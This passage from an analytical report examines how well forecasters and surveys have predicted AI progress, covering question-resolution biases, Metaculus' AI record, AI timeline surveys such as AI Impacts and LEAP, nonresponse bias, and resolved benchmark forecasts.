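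To correct this, the analyst can include the unresolved questions, counting how many of all 100 events happened within three years and comparing that count with the 19 that the forecasts implied. If the events are independent, a count from about 11 to 27 would be unsurprising. A count of 40 would be good evidence that the forecasts predicted the events too late, though the evidence would be weaker if one burst of progress had caused many of them.

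The same bias affects yes/no questions with a deadline. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only in 2036, so if it has resolved by 2024, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another dataset.

Some questions are biased towards "no" instead. If someone had asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the question could only have been settled as "no" by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters only on questions where every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date. This removes the bias but also removes most questions about the distant future.

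### Metaculus' record on AI questions

Three analyses of Metaculus' AI questions appeared between 2021 and 2023. They mostly cover the period before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they measure how well forecasters did in an earlier phase of AI.

#### The early resolutions

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Only seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, but six of those resolved earlier than forecasters expected, which at first suggested that progress was outpacing forecasts.

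The review then included the questions that were still open. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of having happened by then. Even using the lowest probability in each of the review's bands, their forecasts implied that about six of those 11 would have happened, but only four had. Three of the other 30 events also happened, but this is hard to judge because the review did not record their exact probabilities below 25%. There are too few questions to show that forecasters expected events too early, but the fuller count removes most of the reason for thinking that they expected them too late.

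The 41 yes/no questions about AI developments had shorter horizons, with a median of 77 days. Forecasters expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did. If their probabilities were well calibrated and the questions were independent, 11 or fewer would happen only about 2.5% of the time. On 16 numerical questions, forecasters were overconfident. The answer fell within the middle half of their predicted range only twice, when it should have done so about eight times, though their forecasts were too high as often as too low.

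#### Metaculus' own analysis

In 2023, Metaculus responded to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance. That claim rested on a subset of questions with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus included all its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes/no and 88 numerical:

| | Yes/no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
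| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to numerical answers. It treats a forecast as a series of yes/no forecasts about whether the answer will fall below each possible value, and averages their Brier scores. As with the Brier score, a lower score is better.

Metaculus argued that 0.207 could be a respectable score on hard questions. Even a forecaster who knows the true odds will score worse than that on events with probabilities between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

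But the share of questions that resolve "yes" gives a tougher baseline than 50%. That share is about 30% for Metaculus' yes/no questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), and it was similar for the AI questions in the 2021 review, at 11 out of 41. Someone who knew this and answered 30% every time would expect a score of 0.21, which is almost the same as the Community Prediction's and worse than the Metaculus Prediction's. Readers may therefore have learned little from the Community Prediction about which AI events would happen, beyond the fact that most would not.

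On numerical questions, the Metaculus Prediction was slightly worse than the simple median. One explanation, from the discussion below the analysis, is that the median was already overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and extremising increased that overconfidence. Forecasts of AI dates are numerical, so a formula that improves yes/no forecasts may not improve them.

The 152 questions covered company funding, legislation, research trends and export bans as well as technical progress. Metaculus acknowledges that a good record across all of these does not guarantee an accurate forecast on any one of them.

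#### The commissioned tournament

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019 and offered prizes. By June 2023, 69 had resolved, and Prieto, who worked at Open Philanthropy, analysed the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed. He used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Despite the prizes, the average was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work.

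Across all 69 questions, there was no sign that forecasters expected progress to be too fast or too slow. By category, there was:

| Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of research papers | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions. More benchmark questions would have made forecasters look too cautious about AI, and more questions about papers would have made them look not cautious enough. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. Several were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

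Questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts. This fits the theory, because every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and with individual noise of s = 0.30, going from 25 to 100 lowers the expected squared error by only 0.0027. A difference that small would be hard to detect with 69 questions. Prieto also did not find strong evidence that accuracy was worse at horizons of about two years than at horizons of less than one. The questions with the longest horizons, of more than six years, could not yet have resolved, so his data cannot show how accuracy changes over a decade.

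A smaller tournament in late 2019 and early 2020 used a more select group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on numerical questions, far above the 0.70 of the open tournament. This difference does not show that screening improved accuracy, because the two groups answered different questions and only 11 of the select group's numerical questions had resolved.

### Generated questions

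An organiser can avoid hand-picking questions by having a rule or a program write them. Many of ForecastBench's questions follow fixed templates, such as whether conflict in a given region will increase by a given date. Templates leave little room for choosing questions that favour someone, but they produce narrow, repetitive questions.

Programs that write questions from old news produce more varied questions, but they have the worse flaw of including clues to the answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the questions in one such dataset. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

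Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch generated their questions before the events occurred. In autumn 2025, they gave language-model agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles but also revenue forecasts for large American companies. The agents searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then rejected any that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

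All of these questions were due to resolve by 31 December 2025. The researchers resolved them all in January 2026, so early resolutions could not distort the results. An expert checked a random sample of 100 and found that three should have been annulled, which is comparable to Metaculus' historical rate of about 8%. The automatic resolver got four of the 100 wrong.

About 71% of the questions resolved "no", so the set is still skewed. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". Like the Good Judgment Project's questions, the set favours forecasters who expect little to change.

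The filtering also favoured questions that a machine could resolve with near certainty, which rules out many of the vaguer questions people ask about AI. The researchers identified 12 topics in the set, none of which was AI, though they suggest AI development as a subject for future sets. No question had a horizon much beyond three months. For now, the method is a fairer test of general forecasting over a few months than of forecasting AI.

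### Questions chosen for what they would reveal

Organisers who mainly want to learn about a distant outcome can choose questions whose answers would change their view of it. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this approach for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. Their main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which earlier events would most change their answers to that question, then turned the replies into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

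Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is higher when the answer is expected to change the extinction forecast more. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 5% and gives an indicator event a 10% chance of happening. They would raise their estimate to 23% if it happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. The expected change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening has an expected change of about 0.09 points, so it makes a much less useful question.

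McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms:

| Question | Origin | Value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems restrict the money, movement or votes of many people in a country? | Interviews | 3.55% |
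| Will researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass the Turing test set out in a well-known bet? | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The interview questions also focused more on harm caused by AI, which made up 20% of their topics, compared with 7% on the platforms. Nearly half of the platforms' topics concerned faster progress.

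The exact ratios are unreliable because they come from only eight people making quick judgements about remote events. The comparison also measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they may react differently when an event occurs. The platforms had never tried to choose questions for this purpose, so the result is only weak evidence against them. The method is also labour-intensive, since the 75 questions drew on more than 20 interviews.

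Different groups also find different questions informative. The superforecasters, who were sceptical about extinction, put most weight on questions about concrete harms. The experts, who were more worried, also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human intentions. The samples were small, and the groups differed in both outlook and training, so it is unclear which difference explains their preferences. Even so, screening the people who choose the questions may change which questions are chosen.

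Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series opened the extinction question and four of the best indicators to the public. Such questions can guide people's thinking but be of little use for ranking forecasters, because many of the events are unlikely. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each event a 5% chance and another says 1%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by an expected 0.0016 per question, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.017. The better forecaster would need roughly 320 independent questions to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

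## Surveys of AI timelines and the effect of wording and sample

Even when everyone answers the same questions, the organiser decides how to word them and whom to invite. In surveys of AI timelines, changing the wording has moved the combined forecast by decades, while surveying a different well-informed group has usually moved it by only a few years.

### Two experiments with wording

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks when two milestones will become feasible:

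- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

In both cases, respondents ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so full automation should come at most slightly later than HLMI. Respondents have consistently put it more than 50 years later.

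The table combines results from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) with respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
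|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, so they describe what researchers thought 21 months earlier.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a curve to them. They then average everyone's curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. This date can differ from the median of people's answers. In 2016 the median answer for full automation was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), while the averaged curve gave 120.

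AI Impacts randomly assigned questions to respondents, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation. The two groups should have been similar on average, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from the difference between the questions.

However, the questions differed in more than their definitions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Grace and colleagues do not know which of these differences matters most.

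The gap was much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the later dates hard to take seriously because together they imply that machines would do everything better than people, including AI research, for two generations before the last job could be automated.

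The other experiment changed only the form of the question. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI in 2023, the results were:

| Form of the question | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
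| Fixed years | 34 | 2057 |
| Both combined | 24 | 2047 |

The first group's forecasts imply a greater than 50% chance of HLMI by 2043, while the second group's imply a lower than 50% chance. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between them. Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues used a third approach, asking researchers how far their field had progressed towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level. Nobody knows yet which form of question gives the most accurate date.

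### What changed between surveys

AI Impacts has kept the wording of its surveys almost identical, so the trend across them is more reliable than any single date. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so the 2019 results are not fully comparable with the AI Impacts series.

The largest change in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 13 years, came between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six between those years, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. The change therefore seems to reflect a real shift in opinion after the launch of ChatGPT and other advances that year.

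Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the HLMI date. For the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry and writing simple computer programs, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Some difference is to be expected, because faster progress would bring distant milestones forward by more years than near ones. Even so, the HLMI date alone suggests a larger change of opinion than researchers' other answers do.

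### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people repeatedly since it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute chose 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

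LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially active in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the national population.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to:

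- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 standards
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of skill but allows more exceptions. Panellists probably saw the longer definition.

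The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, their median dates for its arrival were 2050 and 2047, respectively.

#### Converting the conditional date

The year 2050 is often easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

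| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That happens between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly over those years. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also 40%, so their overall median is later than 2047.

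This calculation is only approximate because the panellist with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. Suppose three hypothetical panellists spread their conditional probability evenly from 2026 onwards. Each one's overall median is then the number of years to their conditional median, divided by their chance of AGI before 2100:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it happens | Overall median |
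|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2042 | 2046 |
| B | 60% | 2050 | 2066 |
| C | 90% | 2062 | 2066 |

The group's median answers are 80% and 2050, which give 2056 when combined, but the median of the panellists' overall dates is 2066. If B and C swapped probabilities, the group's median answers would stay the same, but the median of the panellists' overall dates would fall to 2053. A panellist who gave AGI less than a 50% chance would have no overall median this century. The institute could avoid the problem by converting each person's answers into an overall date before taking the median.

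### Separating definitions from people

Comparisons within a single survey show how much the date moves when the question or the group changes:

| Change | Held constant | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI to full automation (AI Impacts, 2023) | Population surveyed | 69 years later |
| Fixed probabilities to fixed years (AI Impacts, 2023) | Population and milestone | 17 years later |
| Experts to superforecasters (LEAP, AGI) | Question | 3 years earlier |
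| Experts to superforecasters (LEAP, eight-hour software tasks) | Question | 2 years earlier |
| Experts to the public (LEAP, eight-hour software tasks) | Question | 7 years later |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the first two rows are good evidence that wording matters. The other rows show that groups disagree, but not why. They also cover only two questions, and changing the group could have a larger effect on other questions.

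The type of expert seems to matter little. In LEAP's first three rounds, 7.8% of 408 comparisons between its four types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. The institute also divided members of the public into two groups by their accuracy in other studies, and neither group consistently expected more progress. Screening the public by past accuracy would therefore have changed LEAP's forecasts little.

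Individual experts still disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) attributes 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and 49% to the uncertainty each person expressed. When asked how likely AI was to solve or help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. A panel of a dozen people could produce quite a different median from LEAP's just because of who was on it.

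In AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those who did theirs in North America.

Small differences between groups can also reverse. In LEAP's first three rounds, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but by spring 2026 they gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than experts did. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth rounds, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-level scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. Because the same people answered both times, new recruits cannot explain these increases.

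Dates from different surveys are harder to compare because the surveys define their milestones differently. HLMI includes physical work and must be cheaper than human labour, while LEAP's AGI covers only non-physical work and can cost five times as much as human labour. HLMI therefore looks harder to achieve, yet AI Impacts' respondents gave it an earlier date (2042) than LEAP's experts gave AGI (about 2057 overall).

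LEAP's date might be later because its definition requires AGI to be commercially available and recognised by most of the panel, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. The difficulty of the work cannot explain the later date. The surveys also used different people, dates and methods of combining answers, and LEAP did not tell people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. It is not possible to tell from the published results how much each of these factors contributed to the 15-year difference.

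A looser definition can produce a much earlier date. A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years. The poll is too small to be representative, and its respondents may have been unusually optimistic about AI, so the difference from LEAP cannot be attributed to the definition alone.

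Metaculus' AGI dates raise the same problem. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the site's narrower criteria make its dates earlier. Measuring this effect would require asking Metaculus users and LEAP's panel to forecast AGI using the same definition.

### When a vote forecast became a probability

In its first round, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would say at that time that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

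In its November 2025 report, the institute presented these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability of winning. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Two hypothetical panellists show how much information the question loses:

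- The first sees a 30% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 93% of the panel would choose that scenario. Otherwise only 3% would. The expected share is 0.3 × 93 + 0.7 × 3 = 30%.
- The second is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks 30% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

Both panellists can answer 30%, even though the first thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance of being the panel's top choice and the second thinks it has no chance. If the first panellist gave the median share instead of the average, that panellist's answer would be 3%. Nobody can recover the panellists' probabilities from these answers alone.

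Asking people to predict the panel's verdict makes it possible to reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. One of the report's authors initially defended the wording, arguing that researchers could still express the results as probabilities. By early December, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

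Critics also objected that the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots made coffee in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. The same author, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that people could choose slow progress as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. The 28% figure therefore includes people with very different expectations.

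The AGI question avoids the error because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree. However, the choice of panellists can still affect both the forecast and the resolution, because a more sceptical panel might take years longer to accept that AGI exists. The institute has announced monthly rounds only through 2028, so it is unclear who would vote on AGI in 2050.

### Who answers, and what reweighting can repair

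For its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate for its 2023 survey was 15%.

A low response rate distorts an average only if the people who respond differ from those who don't. If r is the response rate, the error is:

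(1 − r) × (average answer of respondents − average answer of non-respondents)

If 10% of the people surveyed respond, and their average forecast differs from that of non-respondents by ten years, the survey's average would be off by nine years. Raising the response rate to 15% would reduce the error only to eight and a half years if the gap stayed the same. Finding out whether respondents are unusual is therefore more useful than raising the response rate slightly.

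A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI's risks had ignored the survey. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left because they disliked the survey's content.

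AI Impacts also found that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not account for the risk result. It is weaker evidence about the timelines, because people may respond out of excitement about rapid progress rather than worry.

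Reweighting can correct for differences that the organiser can measure. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. If they made up 40% of those invited and their average date was ten years earlier than everyone else's, they would make up 33.6% of respondents, and restoring their weight to 40% would move the overall average about eight months earlier. Women responded at 66% of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers, so reweighting by gender would also change little.

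Weighting by gender and region cannot correct for differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents within each group. Suppose half of all researchers expect HLMI before 2040 and are twice as likely to respond as the other half. Two-thirds of respondents will then expect it before 2040. If the same is true among men and women and in every region, weighting will leave the figure at two-thirds.

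Reweighting also needs enough respondents from each group and a reliable estimate of the group's true size. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey uses to find researchers. Giving more weight to the few who responded would make the result depend heavily on their individual views, and would not represent colleagues who never publish.

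LEAP cannot compare its expert panel with all AI experts because no complete list of them exists. The institute can match its public sample to the population by characteristics such as age and education, but people who regularly take part in forecasting studies may still think differently from others with the same characteristics. A similar correction for the experts would first require deciding how much weight to give an economist's view of AGI relative to a computer scientist's.

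## Resolved forecasts of AI progress

Surveys show that experts, superforecasters and the public disagree about AI, but only resolved questions show whose forecasts were closer to the outcome. Several AI questions that both experts and superforecasters answered have now resolved. Most had horizons of three years or less, and the best-known concern benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems.

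### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. A year later, Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

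| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The first two results were far outside the range that the forecasters had thought likely. However, the large error on MATH depended on the date the question resolved. The record was about 7% until that day, when Google published a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

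Screening forecasters for skill did not prevent the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and its interest in AI. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, but Minerva reached that score in 2022. Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he based this on informal conversations because few had recorded forecasts.

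By June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, could compare several sets of forecasts from the summer of 2022. The open crowd on Metaculus did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. Hypermind's paid forecasters did worst, despite having an extra month of information. Their range for MMLU was again far too low, possibly in part because Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter.

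An unscreened crowd therefore beat a group of paid forecasters, but only on two questions. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it with extra training on mathematics set the MATH record. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, both scores would probably have been lower and Hypermind's forecasts would have been closer to them.

One participant knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before it was public and chose not to forecast that question. Screening for expertise can bring in people with inside knowledge, but they may be unable to use it in their forecasts.

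### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One of the institute's posts, written with Bridget Williams, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

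Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team and asked for new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this design and reports 59 questions. The institute counts 172, probably because many questions asked about more than one year. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, as well as explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

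Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views on threats to humanity.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

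| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 times |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 times |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 times |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 times |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The experts forecast all four questions more accurately, but they also underestimated progress.

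Some of the experts' lead may have come from following AI news. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better at that stage simply because they had already heard about Minerva. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage but still expected less progress than the experts did.

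#### Which questions count

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI disappeared in the total because they did worse elsewhere, including on climate technology:

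| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Expecting less progress made the superforecasters more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. This fits the earlier concern that screening forecasters on geopolitical questions favors people who expect little change.

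A rough calculation shows how easily the mix of questions can change the ranking. Treat each of the four AI questions as a yes/no question about whether the actual outcome would occur. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the superforecasters' average score is then 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. If the superforecasters were better by just 0.028 on each of the other 34 questions, the groups would tie overall:

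| AI questions like these four | Other questions | Overall leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | Superforecasters, by 0.028 |
| 4 | 34 | Tie |
| 8 | 30 | Experts, by 0.028 |

The institute did not score the tournament in this way, so the figures only illustrate the problem. An organiser who kept the better-scoring group could end up with either one, depending on whether the list contained none of these questions or eight. Results on the AI questions are more relevant to forecasts of AI capabilities than the total, but they are based on far fewer questions.

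#### Why four questions are weak evidence

The four results would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were independent. Multiplying the ratios in the first table gives 65, so the outcomes would then be 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Someone who initially thought the two sets equally likely to be right would now be about 98% confident in the experts' set.

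However, the questions are not independent, because progress in language models drove all four results. If a single fact about the pace of progress had decided all of them, the four results together would count for no more than one. The ratio would then be between about 2 and 4, and the same person would be only 68% to 79% confident in the experts' probabilities. The true figure lies between this case and full independence.

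The forecasts themselves were also linked. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, which the institute wrote before these questions resolved, noted that AI experts generally expected capability milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did. The experts may have been more accurate on the four benchmarks more because of this general expectation, which happened to be closer to the truth in these years, than because of any detailed knowledge of the benchmarks.

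Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend more tournaments on intermediate milestones. Such tournaments could distinguish between groups only if their questions did not all depend on the same advances.

#### The median and simple rules

The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This improvement was more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants, so on these questions combining many forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right group.

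Participants also outperformed a comparison sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. Some screening therefore seems worthwhile, although participants had months to discuss the questions and the public did not.

Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that the combined median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions leave skilled forecasters little room to stand out, which may be another reason for the near tie between the groups.

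### AI Digest's survey for 2025

A self-selected group of AI enthusiasts did well on benchmarks the following year. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited its readers and followers on X to forecast several measures for the end of 2025. It received 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, the AI Impacts milestone, by 2030, which is much earlier than most researchers do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results:

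| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems on which human experts score 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

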